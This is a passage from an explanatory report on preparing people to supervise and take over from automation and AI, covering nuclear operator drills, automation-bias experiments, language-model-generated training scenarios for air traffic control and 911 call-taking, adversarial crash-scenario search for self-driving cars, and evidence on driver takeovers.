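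| After falling short, work 40 hours under supervision, including a full plant tour and shift handovers | Before resuming work | Time and renewed familiarity with the plant |
| Pass an operating test | Every year | Performance in a scheduled test |
| Pass a written examination | During each training programme of up to two years | Knowledge |
| Practise 12 listed operations and failures | Every year | Whether practice took place |
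| Practise 15 others | Every two years | Whether practice took place |

The practice list includes normal operations, such as starting the reactor, and failures, such as losing electrical power. It also includes large and small leaks, working out how fast the reactor is losing water, and how the coolant behaves at its boiling point. An operator trained on those items would have practised much of what confused the crew in 1979, but the industry learned how important they were only after an accident.

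A plant does not have to follow the list if the NRC approves a programme in which its owner analyses the operators' jobs, sets learning objectives, designs and evaluates the training, and revises it according to how operators perform at work. This lets trainers add failures that are not on the list.

The shift requirement works well for keeping operators aware of their plant's current state, as do the tour and handovers after a lapse. It does less to maintain emergency skills, because a quiet shift counts as much as an eventful one. An operator could work the required 56 or 60 hours every quarter for a whole career without handling a serious failure.

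The annual test covers those skills, but operators know they are being tested. Boeing 747 pilots had trouble with emergencies they didn't expect, which is a reason not to rely on a pass. A pass also doesn't show how much skill an operator will still have 11 months later, or how they would handle a failure the test didn't cover.

Operators need to practise some listed failures only every two years. If Tatel's estimates apply to them, that is long enough for accuracy to fall considerably, though using related skills in other drills may slow the loss.

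Gan and Gan describe such rules as counting practice and testing proficiency at fixed intervals. They would instead start with how reliably people must detect a given error without the automated check, and how long they must keep doing so before help arrives. For a reactor, that would mean measuring how quickly operators' performance falls and setting the interval between drills accordingly.

Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC has proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. In a letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) says the proposal is part of a revision that covers 47 regulations, and questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated the combined effect of the changes on safety.

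### Trainees whose decision aid failed

Most of the listed failures involve the plant's equipment. A person supervising an AI system also has to cope with failures of the AI itself, which can miss a problem without warning or raise an alarm but give the wrong explanation.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether meeting one of these failures in training protects people against both. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which stayed visible for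 ten seconds.

The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For one group, the aid did not respond to two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told the students which faults they had detected. For the other group, the aid handled all ten correctly.

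Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Result in the test | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
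| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with silent failures worked much better than a warning about them. The difference on the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), even though the percentages correspond to only about 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. On the second missed alarm, the warned group did almost as well as the group that had practiced. Overlooking one real failure seems to have been enough to make most of the warned group watch more closely.

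In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had already met a failure. They found that failures affected people more than trouble-free experience did. This is encouraging for drills, because a few well-chosen failures might be enough to change how someone monitors a system.

When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, students who had learned to watch for silent failures checked its explanation no more thoroughly than the others, and most of them ordered the wrong repair. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice instead. Those participants checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not look at more readings while the aid was silent.

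People apparently learned which function of the aid to distrust and kept trusting the other. The 2008 experiment had 23 students, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the 2006 finding about silence came from an exploratory analysis. But the two results are consistent, and Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that trainees experience failures of every main function of an aid. The list of such failures is manageable, much like the list of vital functions in the reactor procedures. For an AI system that reviews software, it might include missing a bug, reporting one that does not exist, and proposing a fix that causes another.

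Checking the readings was not always enough. On earlier faults, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had looked at 49 percent. But one in five of those who accepted it had just looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. The Three Mile Island operators also had the pressure and temperature available but did not put them together. A drill that rewards people only for opening the right displays would miss this problem, so the feedback should cover what the readings meant.

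The experiment did not measure how long the extra vigilance would last. The students took the test on the same day as the training, and the aid had failed on two of ten practice faults, a far higher rate than an operator would see at work. A month of correct alarms might restore much of their trust in the aid. The students were also novices working alone, whereas reactor operators work in crews. Crews may not be better protected, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

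### Writing new drills for a reactor

Software already produces accident sequences for reactor risk analysis. Some programs simulate an accident and split it into branches wherever a component might work or fail. Trainers could base drills on these branches, and a language model could turn each one into a script with alarms, phone calls and reports from staff elsewhere in the plant.

The simulator limits which of these scenarios are safe to use. Under US rules, a plant's training simulator must respond realistically to the conditions it was designed for, and its owner must test it and correct errors. A new combination of failures may fall outside those conditions, and the simulator may then produce plausible readings even if the real plant would behave differently.

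An engineer can compare a generated scenario with a separate physical model before anyone trains on it, particularly where water starts to boil or an instrument leaves its normal range. Running the scenario with nobody touching the controls would also help. If the automatic systems handle it safely, as they would have with the leak at Three Mile Island, the right response may be to leave them running. Operators also need some drills where that is the right response, or they may learn to take over at every alarm.

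## Air traffic controllers and emergency call-takers: training scenarios written by language models

Language models can already write traffic scenarios for air traffic controllers to practice on and play the callers in practice emergency calls. In the flight-training prototype, a language model only read trainees' answers.

Few of the people in this section supervise AI. Air traffic controllers direct aircraft themselves, and the emergency call-takers are mainly trainees learning the job. Their experience is good evidence of how to make and check a generated drill, but much weaker evidence of whether a drill helps someone take over from a failing machine.

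### From a training aim to a usable drill

Writing scenarios by hand is slow. The journalist Keith Button reports an estimate by Max Li, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, that one script for the managers who plan air traffic across the US takes 15 to 20 hours to write. In medicine, *From prompt to platform* repeats an often-quoted figure of 24 hours to prepare a scenario that lasts 10 to 20 minutes. A language model can write a draft in under a minute, but the draft needs more work before anyone can train on it.

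The trainer starts with an aim, such as practising rerouting traffic when thunderstorms approach an airport. The software also needs a structured description of the setting, including routes, equipment, rules and the parts every scenario must contain. Iob (2024), in *Nuclear Security*, found that simple prompts produced exercises without a detailed timeline, and that the results came closer to human-written exercises once the model had a general structure to follow.

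Some of a scenario's content can come from outside the language model. Li's team built statistical models from data on past weather and delays, which produce random but realistic figures for wind, rain and storms. The language model then writes a script around those figures, so the situation can be new but still possible.

Unchecked drafts can contain absurd errors. In *What Will Happen Next*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that has 5 percent of its battery left but can supposedly travel another 500 kilometres. The car is also on a busy highway in the first step and meets a pedestrian crossing in the fourth. Their system compares each event with a knowledge base and rewrites it if they conflict, then checks whether each event can follow from the one before. Comparing only neighbouring steps could still miss the pedestrian crossing, because the highway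 appears three steps earlier.

Another approach leaves fewer facts to the language model. In *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a structured record holds the facts of a computer break-in and the language model fills in only selected pieces of text, so all the alerts and evidence in the exercise agree. *ScenarioForge* (2026), also about cybersecurity, gives the model more freedom but accepts its draft only after fixed rules confirm that the required software and attack steps exist and work together.

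An expert then reviews what the software cannot check, such as whether the expected response is correct and whether the scenario exercises the intended skill. The automatic checks should run again after any revision, because fixing one part of the scenario can introduce a contradiction in another. The finished scenario is then loaded into the simulator in a compatible format.

### AirTrafficGen: airspace as a graph

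Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the UK air traffic service NATS describe one such generator in detail in *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025). They wanted trainers to be able to request a scenario in plain words, for example by asking for four aircraft, two of which cross paths while the others stay clear.

A controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector, which aircraft cross on set routes. To describe a sector in text, the software turns it into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. It places points 20 nautical miles apart along each route and merges waypoints that are close together. The graph leaves out minor bends but keeps the length of each route and the places where routes meet.

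After discussions with controllers, Gould and colleagues chose twenty nautical miles as the distance at which a controller may need to consider two aircraft together. Aircraft fly that far in two to three minutes, and it is much more than the minimum distance they must keep from each other. No formal definition exists, since controllers judge this case by case.

Aircraft move along the graph in steps. A jet advances one point per step and a slower propeller aircraft one point every two steps. Two aircraft interact if they reach the same point at the same time or swap points. Suppose a jet enters four points from a crossing and, at the same moment, a propeller aircraft enters two points from it. Both reach the crossing four steps later, so they interact. If the propeller aircraft enters one step after the jet, they do not. The language model has to work this out correctly for every pair of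 aircraft, and 30 aircraft make 435 pairs.

The prompt tells the model to find where the routes meet, place the aircraft, and then step through the scenario to look for unwanted interactions. The model lists each aircraft's route, speed and entry time in a form that an airspace simulator can read.

### Avoiding conflicts and creating them

The researchers tested 14 language models on ten invented sectors. In three of the four tests, the models had to write traffic in which no aircraft interacted, and the task was made harder by adding aircraft, lengthening the scenario or adding route crossings. In the fourth, they had to produce an exact number of interacting pairs among ten aircraft. A program counted the pairs in the first correctly formatted answer. The table gives averages for some of the models.

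| Model | Unwanted interacting pairs among 30 aircraft | Pairs too many or too few when asked for 1 | Pairs too many or too few when asked for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 28.4 | 1.95 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 0.50 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.2 | 0.30 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 0 | 1.70 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The fourth test was the hardest and is the most relevant to drills, because a drill needs a problem to solve. When asked for five interacting pairs, eight of the 14 models did worse than random placement. Gould and colleagues point out that realistic scenarios do not require this much control. GPT-5, released in 2025, was close to perfect, so this kind of planning is unlikely to limit newer models.

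In one failed scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro arranged 30 aircraft in sequences along the same routes but miscalculated when one would reach the end of its route, so three pairs interacted. When the researchers told it what had gone wrong, it corrected the scenario. Several models made such corrections, but the researchers do not report how often. A program can give this kind of feedback automatically for anything it can count.

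The full version of AirTrafficGen adds height to its scenarios. In one example, the researchers asked Gemini to make an existing problem harder. A controller could have solved the original by sending one aircraft up to 28,000 feet, so Gemini added a fifth aircraft at that height. Trainers need this kind of variation because it makes a trainee who remembers the first solution find another. The researchers give only examples of the full version's output, without a success rate.

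The automatic score measures whether a scenario matches the request in a simplified airspace, not whether controllers would find it realistic. The graph has only two speeds, while aircraft speed in the simulator varies with height. A planned interaction could happen early or not at all, so the interactions ought to be counted again in the simulator. No controllers rated the scenarios, and Gould and colleagues leave that and unexpected events to future work. For now, AirTrafficGen writes ordinary traffic problems rather than the rare failures that generated drills are meant to cover.

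Later publications have not filled these gaps. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) mentions the method as a way to make controller training more flexible. NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes using a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace, to assess job applicants, with experienced controllers making the decisions. Neither reports a trial of generated scenarios, and no published trial appears to have tested whether controllers learn from them.

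### Simulated callers in Nashville

Nashville's emergency communications department uses a language model in its regular training. The model plays people who call 911, the US emergency number, a role that experienced call-takers otherwise have to perform. *Sim911* (Chen, Chason and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which was developed partly because trainees met only 48 percent of the incident types during their first three-day programme.

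The researchers gave the software 11,841 recorded calls, along with local addresses, maps and emergency protocols. The trainer chooses an incident and a type of caller, and the software finds similar past calls for the model to imitate. Before the trainee receives a reply, other programs check that its format is correct, that it fits the chosen incident and that any address in it exists. If a reply fails, the model tries again, up to a limit of three. Users can also reject replies.

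With the full system, 99 percent of the addresses were real, compared with 61 percent for the language model alone. The figure fell to 89 percent without the checks and to 61 percent without the retrieval of stored material. Good local information therefore mattered more than catching errors afterwards. A wrong address would spoil the drill, because call-takers have to establish where to send help.

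Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, report on the system's wider use. Trainers can choose from 57 types of incident and 100 caller profiles, which gives 5,700 possible combinations. Each profile combines age, emotional state, command of English and vulnerabilities such as a mental health crisis. The range of incidents later grew to more than 200 scenarios. Trainees take the calls on ordinary work phones and hear a voice with background noise. In six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions, an average of about six each.

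After trainers tried an early version, the researchers learned that the variety of callers mattered more than the number of incident types. They had expected more incident types to make the training better. A heart attack reported by a calm English speaker requires different skills from the same heart attack reported by a panicked caller who speaks little English. Counting incident types would miss this difference, just as counting types of engine failure missed what mattered in the pilot experiment at Delft.

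Convincing callers are also hard to produce. In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) found that simulated victims differed from real ones in emotion and grammar. They trained a model to imitate real victims in both respects, and human raters found it more human-like than GPT-4. Their data came from text messages to campus safety teams, so the result may not apply to spoken calls.

### Automated feedback and disputed errors

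After each practice call, the Nashville software shows the trainee which steps they completed or missed. A language model was unreliable when it had to check a whole call against all the rules. In an early experiment, one model's success rate fell from 78 to 42 percent when its input grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (small pieces of text).

The researchers therefore turned 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules. For example, the call-taker must ask for the address within the first three turns. The language model decides only whether a given sentence asks for an address, and ordinary code checks whether the question came in time. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts 94.3 to 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for the best method that used a language model alone. If these figures refer to single requirements, experts would still disagree with nearly one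 judgement on average in a call with 16 required actions. Quality assurance staff check the results against the recordings.

Trainees also disputed the results. One reported a system error because the software gave no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed the trainee had asked for the address but had not confirmed the spelling or cross streets. Staff found that 28 percent of error reports were really trainee mistakes, which Chen and Ma attribute to stress.

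Staff did not explain the other 72 percent of the reports this way, and those may well include real faults. A training centre needs someone to identify the real faults, because changing the software after every complaint would gradually remove the difficult parts of the drill, while ignoring complaints would leave trainees learning from incorrect feedback.

Trainees scored lower on more complex calls and blamed the software more often. The lower scores suggest that trainers can control the difficulty. The feedback at first mostly listed what trainees had missed. After the researchers added what trainees had done well, trainees completed 89 percent of very complex sessions, up from 76 percent. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the increase, and finishing more sessions does not necessarily mean learning more. The study covers a single agency and did not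 measure whether trainees handled live calls better afterwards.

### Choosing what to practise next

A drill programme also has to choose each person's next scenario. For the same call centre, Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PACE*, developed a program that tracks 1,053 small skills, such as asking whether a patient is conscious. It estimates how fast each trainee learns and forgets, and predicts their mastery of a skill after a break as

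mastery before the break × (1 + *κ* × time)<sup>−*ψ*</sup>.

Here *ψ* is the trainee's forgetting rate and *κ* sets the time scale. If *κ* × time is 3, a trainee with a forgetting rate of 0.15 keeps 81 percent of their mastery, while one with a rate of 0.45 keeps only 54 percent and needs to practice the skill again sooner. The same idea could help an employer set a drill interval for each supervisor instead of one for everyone.

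The researchers ran the program on 923 past training records, and its recommendations agreed with the trainers' decisions in 95 percent of cases. This agreement shows that the program can reproduce trainers' judgement, but not that their judgement leads to the best learning. The evidence on learning comes from trainees simulated by another language model. Simulated fast learners became competent after about 22 sessions, compared with 28 under the next-best method. But the researchers gave the simulated trainees the same kind of learning and forgetting rates that the program estimates, and real people may forget less regularly.

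### How experts rate generated scenarios

Experts have compared generated and human-written scenarios more directly in medicine. Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty …*, had GPT-4 write ten scenarios, with 62 patients in total, for emergencies with many injured people, such as a building fire and a mass shooting. Two trauma-certified raters scored the scenarios out of 100 on features such as learning objectives, consistency and materials for debriefing.

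The generated drafts had a median score of 78.5, compared with 94 for two published human-written scenarios. After revision in response to the raters' comments, they also reached 94. A review took about 25 minutes, and the raters did not have to discard any scenario for invented facts.

Some of the improvement is to be expected, since scenarios revised to meet raters' requests should score better on the same scale. Two human-written scenarios are also too few to represent what experts normally produce. Navarro and colleagues note that the scale does not assess how well a scenario tests sorting patients by urgency or sharing scarce resources, which are central to a mass-casualty emergency. The study is still useful for estimating review time. At 25 minutes per scenario, one expert would need about 42 hours to review 100 scenarios.

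Other comparisons are more favourable to the generated material. In *Enhancing Medical Training with AI-Driven Scenario Generation*, nurse trainers could not tell generated scenarios from expert-written ones, and rated the two as equally accurate and creative. In *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios*, medical students rated a generated case at least as highly as a clinician's. Experts had reviewed the generated case first, and the study compared only one case of each kind.

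High plausibility ratings can even be a problem when the aim is to prepare people for rare failures. Li wants air traffic managers to be unable to tell a generated scenario from a real day from the past two or three years. This test is good at catching nonsense, but it may also exclude real possibilities that nobody has seen lately. Operators at Three Mile Island might well have rejected a scenario in which the water level rose during a leak. For unusual scenarios, a physical model or simulator is a better test of what is possible than an expert's sense of what looks normal.

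### From plausibility to real emergencies

Even a plausible and possible scenario may not teach anything. Evidence about drills is more useful the closer it is to the real task, and most of the evidence on generated scenarios is far from that task.

| What researchers measured | Evidence on generated scenarios |
|---|---|
| Plausibility to experts | Good after expert review, but from small studies |
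| Opinions of trainees and staff | Mostly favourable: 9 of 10 people surveyed in Nashville rated the first version at least as good as human-led training |
| Performance during or just after training | Session scores from Nashville, without a control group, and a few short medical trials |
| Performance months later | No published study found |
| Performance in real events | No published study found |

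The medical trials are an advance because they assign people at random. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* assigned 403 people to learn from either real surgical cases or generated ones that three senior specialists had reviewed. Wang, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven virtual standardized patients combined with scenario-based simulation in anesthesiology training*, assigned 60 students to three forms of training, some of which used simulated patients. But the first trial tested people immediately after teaching and the second measured short-term performance in a simulator, so neither shows what people remember months later.

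A broader analysis of 12 randomised trials, *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, found no significant difference between AI-assisted and traditional teaching for clinical assessment and diagnosis. AI-assisted training did better for surgical skills, but there the AI typically monitored trainees and gave them feedback, so the result supports automated feedback more than generated scenarios.

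Evidence on the later effects of human-written exercises is similarly limited. In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies of exercises in which emergency workers talk through a disaster. Ten studies measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning and eight measured performance during the exercise, but only two measured later behaviour and three wider results. A comparison with human-written drills could therefore show that generated ones are cheaper or equally good without showing that either kind prepares people for a real disaster.

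Nashville would be a good place to gather better evidence, because live emergency calls are frequent and the department already reviews some of them. The department could randomly assign trainees to extra simulated calls or ordinary practice, then have reviewers who do not know the assignment score their live calls six months later. This would work for common emergencies, but rare ones would still need a surprise test in the simulator, using scenarios neither group had practised.

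### What carries over to supervising AI

The same production methods should work for drills for people who supervise AI. A generator for these drills also needs reliable local information, checks that do not depend on the language model, and an expert to confirm the right response. The Nashville results suggest that people will dispute their scores, so the software should keep a record that a reviewer can check.

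To prepare people to take over from AI, these drills would have to add an automated assistant that makes mistakes for the person to catch. Currently, a 911 trainee deals only with a difficult caller, and a controller using AirTrafficGen deals only with converging aircraft. The change may soon matter in air traffic control. The 2026 paper on the UK digital twin reports that AI agents perform nearly as well as human controllers in routine scenarios, although it describes certified use as a long way off. Controllers who supervised such agents would need to practise spotting a bad instruction among many good ones.

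The closest proposal is for training the engineers who maintain air traffic systems. *Modernising ATSEP continuation training with AI*, from the air traffic training company Entry Point North, suggests generating rare technical failures for them, such as corrupted flight plans or duplicate aircraft on the screen. It gives no results.

For failures like these, the generator would have to keep two accounts of the same event, one of what is really happening and one of what the automated system shows. The difference between them is the fault that the trainee has to find. An automatic check for contradictions should apply to each account separately, because removing contradictions between the two would remove the fault. The trainee also needs independent evidence, such as a pilot's radio call or a second radar, to work out which account is true.

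## Self-driving cars: searching for rare failures, and what every generator misses

A language model writes a drill from a description of what the trainer wants. Engineers who test self-driving cars also use search generators, which change a traffic situation bit by bit until the car crashes. These can find failures that nobody thought to request, so they may help when drills cover only what their authors foresaw.

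Searching for rare failures solves part of the problem. A search covers only the kinds of change its designers allowed, and engineers use the results mainly to improve the car. Drivers then have to take over less often, but a larger share of the remaining takeovers involve kinds of failure the generator missed.

### From recorded traffic to a crash

STRIVE, a system that Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) presented in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, is an early example of this kind of search. It takes eight seconds of recorded traffic, keeps the first two unchanged, and alters the paths of the surrounding vehicles in the other six until one of them hits the car under test. That car's planner, the software that decides where to drive, can react to the changes.

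Without further limits, the search could simply make another vehicle swerve into the car. STRIVE therefore uses a traffic model, a neural network that has learned from recordings how vehicles usually move. The model describes each vehicle's path with a short list of numbers, and the search adjusts those numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

distance from the tested car + unlikely driving + departure from the recording + other collisions and driving off the road.

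At each step, the software gives the most weight to whichever vehicle is closest to causing a crash, so it doesn't have to choose the attacking vehicle beforehand.

Rempe and colleagues trained their traffic model on recordings that contained no crashes. A strict plausibility rule made collisions hard to produce, so they relaxed it for the vehicle about to cause one. That vehicle still has to move in a physically possible way, and the traffic around it has to look ordinary. "Plausible" here means only that a crash meets these two conditions, so a trainer can't use it to judge how often such a crash would happen.

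A second search then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash. If it finds none, the software discards the scenario, since neither a planner nor a person can learn much from a crash that nobody could have prevented.

A simple rule-based planner crashed in 1.2 percent of the original scenes and 27.4 percent of the altered ones, and the second search found a way to avoid 86.8 percent of those crashes. The search also exposed a known weakness, the planner's inability to change lanes. In most of the head-on scenarios, the planner crashed with every setting the researchers tried.

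When the researchers tuned the planner's settings on both difficult and ordinary scenes, its crash rate fell from 68.6 to 51.4 percent on the difficult scenes but rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent on the ordinary ones. They removed this side effect by giving the planner separate settings for dangerous situations. People can't switch settings like that, so a trainer should check that supervisors who practise on rare disasters still handle ordinary cases well.

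According to NVIDIA's *Generating AI-Based Potential Accident Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, STRIVE can make several different accidents from one recorded drive, but all of them are collisions between vehicles. STRIVE also assumes that the car sees everything around it correctly, so it cannot produce a failure in which the car overlooks a pedestrian.

### Scenes that no car has recorded

Newer generators can go beyond recorded traffic. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless cars in several US cities, built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. The World Model generates the camera and lidar (laser distance sensor) data that a car would record. It can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road, even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one.

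Engineers can control a scene by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and its other users, or describing what they want in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations. The World Model produces sensor data, so it can test whether the car recognises what is in front of it, which STRIVE could not do.

Somebody still had to ask for the elephant. Waymo's announcement gives many examples but doesn't report how many later incidents the generated scenes would have covered. That number would be more useful to a trainer than how strange the examples are.

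Waymo describes the World Model as a way to prepare the Waymo Driver, the software that drives its cars. Rempe et al. and NVIDIA describe STRIVE as a tool for testing and improving software. None of them mentions using the scenarios to train safety drivers, who sit in test cars ready to intervene, or remote operators, who help driverless cars from a distance. Companies may do this without publishing it.

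*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) describes a setup close to a takeover drill. Two people shared control of a simulated car. One drove while seeing only the AI's interpretation of the road, with areas marked as pedestrians, vehicles and so on. The other, the safety driver, saw the normal picture and intervened when the driving became dangerous. The safety driver practised catching a faulty AI's mistakes, but the researchers used the interventions to retrain the AI and did not measure whether the driver improved.

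### How people take over a car

With Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. With Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car requests a takeover. Most experiments measure how long the driver then takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 kilometres an hour to cover about 76 metres. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds.

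Some drivers need far longer than average to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn that a car designed around the average would leave these drivers too little time. They list 11 experiments with a suggested notice period, which was at least seven seconds in ten of them. STRIVE's altered traffic lasts only six seconds, and the escape path it finds can begin immediately. To use such scenarios, a trainer would have to make them longer and check that a way out still existed after a realistic delay.

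Drivers who get little notice respond sooner but tend to overreact, according to Liang and colleagues, while those with more notice usually drive more steadily and have fewer accidents. A drill that scored only response time could therefore reward panicked steering. More notice helps only up to a point, because drivers may take a very early request to take over for a false alarm.

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded. The drivers and situations probably differed too, so the use of simulators may not be the only reason for the gap.

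Experiments also usually warn the driver of the failure. In the meta-analysis, the car made a takeover request in all but 34 of 520 conditions. TU Dresden (2022) similarly reported that fewer than a tenth of published papers dealt with system failures caused by an error. It also found that drivers who were monitoring the car did not always take over correctly.

Recordings from real roads fill some of this gap. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, then removed those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, which left 6,206. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. These drivers had noticed something themselves, or had at least decided not to wait.

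Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining 10 metres a second has three seconds. In 78.5 percent of cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

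This shows that a driver can take control in time and still have the most dangerous second ahead, so a drill should continue until the car is safe again. It doesn't show that the drivers did worse than the system would have. Some of the later danger comes from the situation the driver took over, because a car that is closing in keeps closing in until the brakes have slowed it enough.

### What practice improves

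Drivers take over faster with practice. In the meta-analysis, people took back control one second sooner the second time. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* also reports that takeover times shorten as drivers gain experience with automated driving. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* that a driver's first real takeover request may already be critical, so one rehearsal beforehand might be valuable.

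The one-second gain comes from combining experiments in which people took over twice in one session with experiments in which they repeated the same scenario in another session. People may have improved partly because they expected another request or remembered what was about to happen. The figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the second takeover was safer.

*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared types of training for 48 new drivers, split into three groups of 16. One group received only basic instructions, another also had lessons about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and the third had the lessons and hands-on practice. Both groups that had lessons looked at the road and reacted sooner. The drivers who had practised also steered more smoothly and took fewer glances away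 from the road that lasted over two seconds.

So lessons alone may be enough to make drivers faster, while practice improves how they handle the car. The evidence for practice is modest because the groups were small, the researchers tested many measures, and the results for steering (p = 0.03) and long glances (p = 0.04) were only just significant.

Neither the meta-analysis nor this experiment separately tests whether practising one kind of failure helps with another. Practice at braking for a stopped vehicle may not prepare someone for a car that drifts out of its lane, since varied practice gave pilots in the Delft experiment no clear advantage on an unrelated failure.

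### How a drill score can hide falling readiness

If practice helps mainly with the failures people have practised, its value depends on how often those failures occur. Suppose, using invented figures, that supervisors handle half of all takeovers successfully without drills, and that drills raise this to 90 percent for the kinds of failure they cover.

| Illustrative situation | Real takeovers of drilled kinds | Success on drilled kinds | Success on the rest | Overall success | Drill score |
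|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drills | None | – | 50% | 50% | – |
| Drills cover most failures | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| The AI has learned to handle most foreseeable failures | 30% | 90% | 50% | 62% | 90% |
| The same, and drills have taught a wrong reflex | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% | 90% |

For example, 82 percent is 0.8 × 90 plus 0.2 × 50. In the last row, supervisors do worse than if they had never had a drill, yet the drill score has not changed.

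Coverage could fall like this if a company used the same generator to train its AI and to drill its supervisors. Engineers would fix the failures that the generator found, but supervisors would keep practising them. As engineers fixed more of these failures, the drills would become less like the takeovers that supervisors still had to make.

A lower success rate would not necessarily make the roads more dangerous, because there may also be fewer takeovers. Suppose a fleet starts with 1,000 takeovers a year, 200 of them of undrilled kinds. At 82 percent success, 180 fail. If the AI then learns to handle most of the other 800, the fleet might have about 286 takeovers a year, with the same 200 making up 70 percent of them. At 62 percent success, about 109 fail.

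The wrong reflex is a more serious problem, because with it about 169 of the 286 takeovers go wrong, compared with 143 if nobody had done any drills. At 80 percent coverage, the same reflex would have lowered overall success only from 82 to 76 percent, still far better than no drills. With these figures, drills that teach the wrong reflex do more harm than good once coverage falls below about 43 percent, so a programme could begin as a clear success and become harmful without anyone changing it.

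Kowol and colleagues saw how such a habit might begin. Drivers who saw only the AI's interpretation of the road at first braked suddenly when it showed small patches marked as pedestrians or vehicles. They learned to ignore these patches because earlier ones had been false. This made their driving smoother, but someone with that habit might also ignore a patch that marked a real pedestrian.

### When the generator and the AI share a blind spot

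The calculation so far assumes that coverage falls because engineers fix what they can foresee. Coverage could also be low from the start if the model that writes the drills overlooks the same things as the AI people supervise. This is especially concerning when both are language models, because companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one set of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them, so improving the models will not by itself remove the problem.

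In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

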